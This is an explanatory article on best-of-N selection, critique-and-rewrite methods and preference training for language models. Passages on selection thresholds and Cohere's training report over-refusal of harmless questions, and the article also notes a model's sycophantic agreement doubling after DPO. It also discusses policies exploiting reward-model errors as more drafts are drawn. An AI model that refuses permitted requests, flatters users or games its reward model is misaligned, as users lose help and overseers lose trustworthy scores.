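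To correct for this, the system requires a higher score as it writes more drafts. It writes 16 drafts and stops if the best one scores above 0.60. Otherwise it writes 16 more and requires a score of 0.75. These thresholds were set using prompts on which the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose 90% of single drafts on such prompts score below zero. The threshold for 16 drafts is then the score that 99.3% of drafts fall below, because 0.993 to the 16th power is about 0.9. The best of 16 drafts therefore has about a 10% chance of passing, the same as a single draft's chance of scoring above zero.

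| Method | Unacceptable winners accepted | Acceptable winners rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-32, accept any score above 0 | 210 of 387 (54%) | 74 of 1,613 (5%) |
| Two batches of 16 with rising thresholds | 63 of 399 (16%) | 548 of 1,601 (34%) |

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% drop in false acceptances, from 210 to 63. But for each bad answer the stricter system stopped, it also rejected about three good ones. That could be acceptable for a customer-service bot that passes hard cases to a person, but if the system simply refuses to answer, the result is over-refusal again. The experiment also measured film-review sentiment with simulated raters, whereas real raters can reject only the faults they notice. It therefore shows that the method can work in principle but provides little evidence about medical advice.

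### Choosing N as the scores come in

Rho and Lee's system can also save time. With the threshold left at zero, it stopped as soon as a batch contained a draft with a positive score, and the average time per prompt fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. False acceptances rose from 210 to 225.

A system can make N, the number of drafts, adaptive by writing one draft at a time and stopping when another is unlikely to be worth writing. This fully sequential approach saves the most drafts but makes the user wait the longest. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, compromise by allowing at most two batches. After the first batch, their method determines whether to write a second and how large to make it.

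To make that decision, the method converts scores to percentiles among all the drafts the policy might write for the prompt. This removes the arbitrary level and scale of the raw scores. If the best draft so far is at percentile u (written as a fraction), a second batch of N drafts is expected to improve it by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If the best draft so far is at the 80th percentile, the expected improvement from a second batch of eight is 10 percentile points. If it is at the 95th, the expected improvement is less than 1 point. The system writes the second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the compute and the added wait combined. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, since a busy server will probably still be busy a few seconds later.

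Since u is unknown, the system has to estimate it from the scores in the first batch. A simple estimate tends to be too high, so the system stops too early. Jacobson and colleagues correct for this with a regression trained on other prompts.

The tests used stored scores from four language models and three reward models, with simulated waiting times. When waiting carried no penalty, the method matched the average percentile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer drafts. Knowing u exactly would have cut the number of drafts by 25%. Writing drafts one at a time, with a known distribution of scores, could save at most 48.75%, so the two-batch limit and errors in estimating u prevented most of the possible saving.

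When the researchers counted waiting time as well as drafts, with one second equal to 100 drafts, the results depended heavily on the server. If a batch took the same time whatever its size, the method's combined total was no lower than best-of-40's. The total was 2.6% lower if half the time depended on batch size and 28.2% lower if all of it did, as when a full server has to write the drafts in turn. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on a live server.

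Percentiles also don't show how hard a prompt is. The best of eight drafts is at about the 89th percentile on average whether the drafts are all excellent or all terrible, so this kind of adaptive N responds mainly to luck in the first batch. Rho and Lee's version can stop early on an easy prompt and generate more drafts on a hard one, because its scores have a meaningful zero.

### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

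When the score is unreliable, a developer might do better with a more cautious rule than returning the highest-scoring of N drafts. Two theoretical papers reach seemingly opposite conclusions about this, and Adam Block co-wrote both.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that every answer has a true reward that nobody observes directly. They judge a selection method by comparing the average true reward of the answers it returns with that of answers from a better target policy. They measure the reward model's quality by its error, ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards over drafts from the policy being sampled.

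The result also depends on *coverage*, C, which is higher when the original policy covers the target's answers less well. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the original policy, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives one answer and the original policy gives it one time in 50, C is 50.

They prove that no method that only samples and scores drafts can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ × √C × ε. A policy that rarely writes good answers therefore limits every selection rule, however clever. For best-of-N they prove a guarantee that, without constants and logarithms, is

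shortfall ≤ C/N + √N × ε

Best-of-N can control two risks only through the choice of N. The C/N term is the risk that none of the drafts is good, and it shrinks as N grows. The √N × ε term is the risk of choosing a draft because its score is wrong, and it grows with N. For example, suppose the reward model overrates 1% of drafts by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly, so ε is 0.05. The chance of at least one overrated draft is 4% with four drafts and 63% with a hundred.

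With the best compromise, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical limit is proportional to ε. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an error ε of 0.008 gives a shortfall of 0.04, compared with a limit of 0.008 (ignoring C and the constants). Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of N avoids this gap, and that a more cautious selection rule can close it.

Best-of-N does reach the better rate in ε under a stricter version of coverage, which uses the largest probability ratio instead of the average. But the largest ratio can be far larger than the average. If the target gives one answer 0.1% of the time and the original policy gives it one time in a million, the ratio for that answer is 1,000, though it adds only 1 to the average. A guarantee based on the largest ratio would be nearly useless in that case.

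Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how the earlier paper measures quality. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody sees a true reward, and one may not exist. Multiplying every score by 10 also changes the squared error, even though best-of-N would still choose the same drafts.

They use comparisons for both measurements instead. They judge a selection method by its win rate, the share of the time its answers are truly better than fresh drafts. The reward model's error is the share of random pairs of drafts that it ranks the wrong way round, with a disagreement over a tie counting as half. With these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that samples and scores drafts, up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that the cautious rule from the earlier paper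 can have a much lower win rate. They say the two results don't formally contradict each other.

The results differ because average reward depends on how bad the bad answers are, and win rate doesn't. Suppose a selection rule returns an answer slightly better than a fresh draft 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous answer the other time. Its win rate is about 99%. But if the dangerous answer does 1,000 times as much harm as each small improvement does good, the rule is much worse than not selecting.

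For warmth or clarity, the win rate seems the more sensible measure, and Sriraman and Block make a good case that developers needn't replace best-of-N there. For safety, the size of the loss matters, so the earlier paper's warning is more important, although someone has to decide how to quantify the harm. When a reward is yes or no, such as whether an answer is acceptable, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal on both.

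"Optimal" here means only that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, and that guarantee can be weak. Sriraman and Block's guarantee includes a loss of about N, the number of drafts, times the share of pairs that the reward model gets wrong. If it gets one pair in ten wrong, that term reaches 100% at N = 10, and the theorem is no help in deciding whether to write 10 drafts or 50.

Both papers find that too large an N does harm, and Huang and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to tell where the harm begins for a particular prompt. Sriraman and Block suggest returning a random draft from a fixed top share, such as the best tenth, so that extra drafts stop making things worse. The developer then has to choose the share instead of N.

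## Rewriting a draft and keeping the better version

Writing more drafts doesn't help when every draft has the same fault. A rewrite can fix the fault directly, though it can also introduce new ones, so a careful system compares the rewrite with the original before using it. One round goes like this:

1. The reward model scores the draft.
2. A person or a model writes down what is wrong with it.
3. A model rewrites the draft to fix those faults.
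4. The reward model scores the new version.
5. The system keeps the new version if it scores higher by at least a set margin. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

The next round starts from whichever version the system kept.

The rewrite has to outscore the original by a margin because scores contain errors. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a rewrite that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of comparisons with the original. A developer who wants more certainty can require 2 points, which raises the figure to 88%. Suppose the errors in the two scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rewrite that is only as good as the original then passes half the time with no margin and 8% of the time with a margin of 1. But with that margin, a rewrite that is truly half a point better also fails about three times out of four.

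Draft A from the tablet example was friendly but left out what the advice depends on, and its helpfulness (0.9) times its safety (0.3) was 0.27. Suppose that in one round the critic writes that the answer never asks which drug the user takes, that a double dose of some blood-pressure drugs can make people faint, and that the tone is fine. The rewrite keeps the friendly opening, tells the user not to double up without checking, explains why and suggests calling a pharmacist. If it scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, the product is 0.72, and the system keeps it. The rewrite also beats draft B, the best of the original three at 0.57, because it combines A's tone with B's conditions.

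A second round might add a warmer last line and raise helpfulness to 0.82. The product would then be 0.738, a gain of 0.018, which is below the margin of 0.1, so the system would keep the earlier version. A vaguer criticism in the first round, such as "be safer", could have produced a refusal like draft C, whose product was 0.10, and the system would have kept draft A.

### What a written criticism adds

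A score of 0.27 indicates that draft A has a problem, but not what the rewriting model should change. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar complaint about preference pairs. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a separate accuracy score doesn't help much with an answer thousands of words long, because it doesn't show where the mistakes are. A sentence of criticism can identify the mistake and how to fix it.

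The model still has to be able to follow the criticism. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by giving models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and telling them to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time. Newer models are far better at following instructions, but small ones can still struggle. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its answers over several rounds, and the average score of its new drafts fell.

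Criticism can also be wrong, or correct about something trivial. A lot therefore depends on who or what writes it.

### Criticism from people and from models trained on it

Scheurer and colleagues used human feedback in their method, *imitation learning from language feedback*. A model summarised a Reddit post, and an annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming. A 175-billion-parameter model then wrote five rewrites. To choose one, the researchers asked the model whether each rewrite used the feedback to improve the summary, and scored it by the probability of "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question. They then trained the summarising model on the chosen rewrites.

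That score only weakly predicted which rewrite people would prefer. In their rankings, the chosen rewrite beat a random one 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Picking the longest rewrite did better, at 65%. The method also has no step that keeps the original summary if all five rewrites are worse. It can make training data but can't help a user who is waiting for an answer, because a person has to read every draft.

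Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, used feedback written by people to train a model to write feedback on answers. They recruited over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries. Three to five annotators reviewed each answer, each writing 50 to 250 words that began with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most, because the outliers they had checked tended to be mistaken. Other annotators then edited the answers to follow the feedback. They skipped answers that most reviewers had called perfect, because there was nothing to improve, and answers that most had called unhelpful, because those needed writing from scratch.

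A *feedback model* was trained on the feedback on 81,642 answers, and an *edit model* was trained on the edits to 14,461 answers. With a third model writing the initial draft, the system could criticise and edit answers without a person.

At first the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback pointed to clear faults. The researchers suspect that this was encouraged by the training loss, which measures how well the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word). Human editors leave most of a text unchanged, so a model that copies everything gets most tokens right.

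To stop the copying, they built preference pairs from 3,274 answers. Half the pairs compared a good edit with one that ignored the feedback and followed the annotator's own ideas, and the other half compared a good edit with an exact copy of the original. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on the edit model, and the copying stopped.

It's less clear that the answers got better. On Arena Hard, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, a change well within the error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the score fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

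Results from other versions of the system suggest that feedback matters mainly for difficult prompts. The drafting model scored 85.0 on Arena Hard without editing. When it criticised and edited its own answers, it scored 84.6, and its answers grew 63% longer. An edit model trained without feedback scored 84.5 on Arena Hard but did better on AlpacaEval than any version with feedback. These differences on Arena Hard are about the size of the error, so they are only suggestive. A weaker drafting model gained much more from the trained feedback and edit models, rising from 62.4 to 74.8.

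The researchers then increased different parts of the system:

| What increases | Range | Arena Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts, with no editing (best-of-N) | 2 to 16 | 86.4 to 88.5 |
| Drafts, each of them edited | 2 to 16 | 89.0 to 90.2 |
| Useful criticisms of a single draft | 2 to 16 | 87.0 to 89.0 |
| Edits from one set of criticisms | 2 to 16 | 88.4 to 89.6 |
| Drafts and useful criticisms together | 8 drafts, 16 criticisms each | 91.0 |

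Much of the model's feedback only described or praised the draft, so the system had to write 64 critiques to get 16 useful ones. It found those by counting words such as "however" and "lack".

Wang and colleagues also kept the rewriting the same but used a newer reward model to pick the final answer. That change alone raised the Arena Hard score from 91.0 to 92.7, the best result as of 5 March 2025 and just above DeepSeek-R1's 92.3.

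In a small human test, annotators compared the full system's answers with single unedited drafts on 50 prompts. For six prompts, at least one annotator judged both answers invalid. On the other 44, they preferred the full system's answer 16 times and the single draft 7 times, and judged the rest about equal. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. The researchers had filtered out unsafe prompts and answers before collecting the data, so the experiments did not test whether editing makes answers safer.

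### Asking a model to explain the score

Li and colleagues use no human criticism and no extra training. Their method, Test-Time Preference Optimization, has the policy explain the reward model's scores and then act on its own explanation:

1. The policy writes five drafts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy reads the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts and explains why one is better.
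3. It turns the explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It follows those instructions to write five new drafts, and the reward model scores them.
5. The system adds the new drafts to the old ones and repeats from step 2, using the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts so far.

After two rounds, the procedure returns the draft with the highest score. For a test question about how to get water in the desert, the policy generated feedback that the losing draft was oversimplified and that the winner was good because it described several methods. It then generated instructions to add more examples and explain the limits of each method.

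The policy's explanation of why one draft outscored the other is only a guess, because the reward model outputs only numbers. If the better draft won just because it was longer, the policy might attribute the score to thoroughness and write something even longer. But seeing the worst draft does seem to help. When the policy revised the best draft without seeing the worst one, scores rose less from the second round on than when it saw both.

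Most of the improvement came in the first round. On Arena Hard, two rounds of rewriting raised the score of a Llama 70-billion-parameter model with no preference training from 44.1 to 69.7. Meta's preference-trained version scored 59.0 without rewriting and 69.5 with it. On maths problems with definite answers, the first model's score rose from 61.8% to 71.2%.

The gains may depend on the benchmark. In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2025) ran the method on compressed versions of the same models. The untrained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3% to 18%, but its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose only from 5.5 to 6.0. Their own method, in which the policy compares several of the best drafts and merges their strengths, reached 8.4 on the same benchmark.

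The safety results are also modest. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful topics, the preference-trained model's average score rose from −6.4 to −3.6. But that score came from the same reward model that had guided the rewriting, so a rise was almost guaranteed. On XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous and refuses truly dangerous ones, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.6%, as judged by a separate classifier.

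If a judge grades several qualities separately, a system can use the grades to decide what to fix. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this approach in CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. A judge model grades each answer on qualities such as honesty and depth, notes its weaknesses and averages the grades. If the average is below a threshold, the system asks for one rewrite to improve the lowest-graded quality. The judge then grades the rewrite, and the system keeps it if the new average reaches the threshold. Stopping after one rewrite limits the risk that repeated rounds will inflate the grades without improving the answer.

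However, the average can hide a serious fault. Suppose an answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on three qualities and 0.1 on honesty. Its average is 0.675, which fails a threshold of 0.7. A rewrite that raises honesty to 0.3 brings the average to 0.725 and passes, although it is still mostly dishonest. Unlike a margin, a threshold ignores the size of the improvement, so it accepts a gain from 0.69 to 0.70 and rejects one from 0.30 to 0.65. That makes sense for training data, because developers can discard bad examples, but a waiting user would be better off with the 0.65 rewrite than with the original.

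### Correcting answers without a score

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer, then write a corrected answer directly, with no written criticism or score. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators produced the training data by revising answers according to written principles and leaving good ones unchanged. The small model doesn't need access to the other model's weights, so developers can use it with a commercial model they reach only over the internet.

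Here, the small model was deliberately trained to copy answers unchanged before it learned to correct them, and this warm-up improved its results. Nvidia's researchers, by contrast, tried to eliminate copying. The two findings are compatible because a good editing model has to leave good answers alone and still change bad ones.

The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter corrector on answers from 11 models. On two sets of questions about harmful topics, it improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. The larger helpfulness figure in the paper's abstract, 68.9%, matches the average of two other tests, one on empathy and one on summarising dialogues.

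The averages also hide big differences between models. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained 47.0% and 70.7% in harmlessness on the two sets. Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had a lot, gained 2.4% and 4.1%, and on one set its helpfulness fell by 6.6%.

Ji and colleagues say their corrector outperforms asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer, but their figures are mixed. For GPT-4, self-criticism improved helpfulness more than the corrector did (26.6% against 17.5%) but improved harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%). For Beaver-7B, self-criticism made answers 11.6% less harmless, while the corrector made them 9.0% more harmless.

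*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. The large model writes a sentence, and the small model either copies it or rewrites it. The large model then continues from the small model's version, which prevents an early mistake from shaping the rest of the answer. If the first sentence is an instruction to take two tablets, the small model can change it before the large model writes a paragraph explaining how. But the small model has to judge each sentence without access to the ones that follow, so it may add a warning that the next sentence would have included anyway.

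Lou and colleagues report that pairing a 2-billion-parameter corrector with Llama2-70B-chat improved helpfulness by up to 41.2% and harmlessness by up to 36.0%, as judged by GPT-4. Elsewhere the paper gives 76.1% for helpfulness, so the size of that gain is uncertain. As the system corrected more sentences, harmlessness kept rising, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers became too wordy. A rule that compared the corrected answer with the original might have caught this.

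None of these systems requires a rewrite to win by a margin, and most never compare it with the original at all:

| Design | Source of the criticism | What decides whether to use a rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheurer and colleagues | A person | A model picks the best of five rewrites |
| Wang and colleagues | A trained feedback model | With several edits, a reward model picks the best |
| Li and colleagues | The policy, explaining the scores | The highest score among all drafts, old and new |
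| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | A judge model's lowest grade | The average grade must reach a threshold |
| Ji and colleagues | None | Nothing, so the user always gets the corrector's version |

Test-Time Preference Optimization is the only one of the five methods that can return an original draft as its final answer, which gives it some protection when rewriting makes the drafts worse. The 8-billion-parameter model's new drafts scored worse on average with each round, but the system could still return one of its first five drafts.

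### Protecting facts and meaning

A reward model for style can give a higher score to a rewrite that has lost something important. For example, a friendlier version of draft B might score higher for warmth but no longer mention the pharmacist.

*Dr Genré* (Li, Nham and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of a rewriting model into three objectives. *Agreement* means that the rewrite follows the instruction. *Coherence* means that the whole text stays consistent. *Conciseness* means that the model makes no unnecessary edits. In the paper's example, the original text gives the birth date of Annette Kowalski, the business partner of the painter Bob Ross, as unknown. A rewrite that supplies the date must also correct a later sentence that calls their age difference unknown, but it should not change what the text says about the cause of Ross's death.

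The researchers trained one reward model for agreement and another for coherence, both on a larger language model's judgements. They scored conciseness with a formula based on the share of words that the rewrite changes. They then added the three scores and used the total for reinforcement learning. The weights depend on the task, since correcting a fact should change less of the text than making an email more enthusiastic. The table shows results for correcting false claims.

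| Method | Agreement | Coherence | Share of text changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap each false claim for the correct one | 0.92 | 0.41 | 1.1% |
| Train the model to imitate example rewrites | 0.80 | 0.54 | 2.1% |
| Train it further with the three rewards | 0.79 | 0.64 | 2.7% |

Directly swapping the claims followed the instruction best and changed the text least, but it often left the rest of the text contradicting the new facts. The extra training improved consistency, and factual accuracy was almost the same for all three methods. A judge model scored agreement and coherence, and no people evaluated the rewrites.

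None of the three objectives directly rewards preserving the original meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not take two tablets" reverses the instruction, but it changes little of the text and can leave it coherent. For style rewrites, the researchers measured whether the new text kept the original information, using a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They ran the model in both directions, which can reveal lost or added information, but didn't include the result in the reward.

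Developers could use a check like this to reject any style rewrite that loses or adds a claim, however warm it sounds. The check would be wrong for draft A's first rewrite, which was meant to change the advice. It therefore makes sense to correct the content first, then allow only style changes that keep the corrected meaning. The order of checks matters in CuratorKIT, which compares answers with their source text before grading their quality, but repeats only the quality grading after a rewrite. An invented detail that made the rewritten answer seem deeper could get through.

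### When to rewrite and when to sample again

A rewrite takes more computing than another draft because the system also has to write the criticism. A fair comparison of the two methods gives each the same amount of computing.

Wang and colleagues come close to this. They estimate that the system that scored 91.0 generated about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, the same as best-of-16, which scored 88.5. But the system's eight drafts and eight edits already account for 16 answers, so the estimate seems to leave out the 64 criticisms it wrote for each draft. If each criticism was as long as the annotators' feedback, about 440 characters, and each answer was about 2,200 characters, the criticisms add the equivalent of roughly 100 more answers.

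Between 2 and 16 drafts, best-of-N gained about 0.7 points each time the number of drafts doubled. If that continued, which is optimistic, using the whole budget for drafts would score about 90.5. By the same arithmetic, one draft with ten criticisms and one edit takes about as much generated text as four drafts. It scored 87.0, compared with 87.1 for best-of-4 based on the trend. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that rewriting had little or no advantage for the same amount of generated text.

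The evidence from Li, Hu and colleagues is more favourable. Their method generated 15 drafts in two rounds, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to those of best-of-60 in 57.5%. These draft counts leave out the one explanation and one set of instructions generated in each round, but even if each of those four texts were twice as long as a draft, the total would be equivalent to 23 drafts. The method makes the user wait longer, because two rounds of rewriting need seven steps in a row, while best-of-N can generate all its drafts at once.

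Rewriting also takes less computing than training only up to a certain number of questions. Li, Hu and colleagues estimate that preference training for the same model takes as much computing as their method uses on about 7,800 questions. A developer with millions of users would pass that number quickly.

Whether to rewrite a draft or sample more depends mostly on how often the policy answers the given question correctly without a rewrite. Suppose a rewrite takes as much compute as four drafts. If 5% of drafts mention that the advice depends on the drug, four more drafts have a 19% chance of including one that does, so a rewrite that fixes the omission even half the time is better. If 30% of drafts mention it, the chance rises to 76%, and sampling is better than that rewrite. This assumes the reward model scores the good draft highest. The system can estimate the percentage from its first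 few drafts, and if they all have the same fault, it should rewrite the best of them.

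## Training the model on the selected answers

Returning the best of 16 drafts means generating all 16 every time a user asks a question. Developers can avoid most of that computation by selecting drafts offline, on a fixed set of prompts, and training the policy on the results. Suppose the policy writes 16 drafts for each of 50,000 prompts, or 800,000 in all. The trained policy then writes one draft per question instead of 16, so the 15 it saves each time make up for the offline drafts after about 53,000 questions, not counting the training run. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) also moves the extra drafting into training, using a model that ranks its own answers by confidence. The model writes K drafts per prompt during training data collection and one per question afterwards.

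Training on the selected answers makes mistakes harder to undo. If a reward model only selects drafts for live users, a developer can fix a fault in it by replacing the reward model. After training, the fault is in the policy's weights and stays there even if the reward model is replaced.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Lambert describes the procedure and gives typical settings:

1. The developer chooses prompts, often reusing those from instruction tuning, the earlier stage that teaches a model to answer requests.
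2. The policy writes 10 to 30 or more drafts for each prompt. The temperature, which controls how varied the drafts are, is usually between 0.7 and 1.0, because near-identical drafts leave little to choose between.
3. The reward model scores every draft.
4. The developer keeps the highest-scoring draft for each prompt.
5. The policy trains on those drafts with the same loss as in instruction tuning, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to each token of the answer.

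Some researchers call this method RAFT. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) also lists "Best-of-N" as a name for it, which can cause confusion because that term also refers to selecting answers without any training.

Developers can repeat the procedure with the newly trained policy. If the policy learned to reproduce the results of best-of-4 perfectly, a second round of best-of-4 would give the same answers as best-of-16 from the original policy, because the best of four winners, each chosen from four drafts, is the best of all 16. Two rounds need eight drafts per prompt instead of 16, and three rounds match best-of-64 with 12. The policy would also end up as far from the original as if it had learned to reproduce best-of-16 or best-of-64 directly. Real policies imitate imperfectly, so the gains are smaller in practice.

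Lambert is puzzled that nobody has published a fully open reproduction of the method. He guesses that training the reward model involves subtle tricks.

### Training on pairs

Rewriting a draft produces a preference pair, with the refined answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. Developers can also take the rejected answer from another source. In *CuratorKIT*, a rewrite that passes the judge's threshold becomes the preferred answer, while the rejected answer is generated to be worse. If a pair fails because the rejected answer is too good, the library doesn't attempt a rewrite, since improving the preferred answer wouldn't fix the problem.

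*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s/β) and then rescales. Solving that formula for s shows that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made it, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry rule, so the loss for a pair is

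loss = −log σ(β × (log W − log L))

W is the winner's probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before training. L is the same ratio for the loser, and σ is the logistic function. With β set to 0.1, some values are:

| Change since training began | W | L | Implied score gap | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Winner 10 times as likely | 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
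| Loser a tenth as likely | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Winner half as likely, loser a thousandth | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of W to L, so raising W tenfold or cutting L to a tenth reduces it equally. The last row has the lowest loss even though the good answer has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, and the pair contains no information about whether those are good.

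### What the losing drafts contribute

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes a losing draft less likely only because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, whereas DPO lowers its probability directly. In the tablet example, fine-tuning on draft B makes its conditional advice more likely, and DPO with B preferred over A also makes A's incomplete answer less likely. But the pair doesn't mark which part of A was at fault, so A's friendly tone may become less likely too.

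*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports an experiment on how much the rejected answer matters in DPO. One Nemotron model wrote maths answers, and another trained with DPO on pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 57.3% when the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, 57.1% when both were wrong, 56.7% when both were right, and 56.6% when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore helped slightly, whether or not the preferred answer was right, which fits earlier findings that lowering the probability of rejected answers often dominates DPO training. But the differences are small, and even reversing the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

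The Canadian company Cohere had a different experience with its model Command A. *Command A* (2025) reports that imitation worked well without strictly checking the maths solutions, but that correctness was critical when training on pairs, partly because a mistake can swap the winner and the loser.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by DPO can help a weak model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this on chemistry problems with two Qwen models. The 8-billion-parameter model initially scored 31.0%, rising to 42.8% after both steps and 37.1% after DPO alone. Both approaches used almost the same number of preference pairs, so that doesn't explain the difference. The 27-billion-parameter model changed little from its initial 79.0%, scoring 79.6% after both steps and 78.8% after DPO alone. One possible reason is that the smaller model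 rarely wrote good answers before training and needed more examples of them. Chemistry problems have definite answers, so these results may not carry over to style.

### From Llama 2 to current open models

Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, among the models that used rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta also had annotators edit some of the answers they had chosen, and ranked the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer third. Each of these rankings contains three preference pairs, and the edited answer is preferred in two of them.

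Cohere used similar steps for Command A. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt and rewrote the better one, unless the two tied or it already had the top rating. Cohere used the rewrites both as examples to imitate and as the preferred answers in pairs. In a final "polishing" phase, it generated four drafts per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. It then trained the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. Cohere also dropped prompts whose answers had a low average score. That could remove good prompts too, since the scores aren't comparable across prompts.

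Cohere found that imitation was more efficient than training on preference pairs at making the model safe, but that pairs were crucial for limiting over-refusal. It therefore combined the two in one training stage, using examples of safe behaviour for imitation and pairs that rewarded helpfulness, with the two losses weighted equally. A plausible explanation is that a needless refusal can be the rejected answer in a pair, whereas imitation never directly makes a refusal less likely.

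The French company Mistral AI generates its pairs during training. In *Ministral 3* (2026), its researchers describe *online* DPO, in which the current policy writes two drafts for each prompt and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses that probability instead of a simple winner and loser. If the reward model gives draft A a 70% chance of being better, the loss is

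0.7 × (loss if A wins) + 0.3 × (loss if B wins)

The loss is lowest when the implied score gap is 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance under the Bradley-Terry rule. With a simple label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so training would widen the gap for a near-tie as if it were a clear win.

Fresh drafts also show the policy's current faults. Ministral sometimes repeated itself endlessly, so Mistral automatically counted any looping draft as the loser. Pairs written in advance by other models might contain no such loops. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than fine-tuning alone or DPO on a fixed set of pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which online methods also outperformed purely offline ones.

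Other developers train on pairs without selecting or rewriting the policy's own drafts. In many of the pairs in *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models write longer answers, so the developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. This doesn't remove every unwanted trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage. *EngGPT2* (2026), which supports Italian and English, used fine-tuning followed by Anchored Preference Optimization, as SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 had done. Anchored Preference Optimization is a variant of DPO that also controls whether each answer's probability should rise or fall.

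### Pairs made from edits to marked passages

Two independent drafts usually differ in many ways, and one is rarely better in all of them. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, made pairs that differ in one fault at a time. Annotators read a question, a source document and two answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and chose the better answer. They also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It credits the wrong source for a claim". They marked about five disliked passages per answer but only one liked passage for every two answers.

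The same Llama model then revised each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked passage per step. An answer with three disliked passages produced a chain of four versions. Each version counted as better than the one before it, so the chain gave three preference pairs. The 277 answers gave 1,303 pairs. An automatic check discarded chains in which a step changed more than one place, and the model rewrote them.

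The researchers trained the Llama model on several kinds of pairs and had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. They converted the 263 comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A judge model separately made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training | Elo from people | Elo from the judge model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
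| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs, better draft over worse draft | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit over original | 1525 | 1435 |
| Final rewrite over original | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version over the one before, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version over the one before, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

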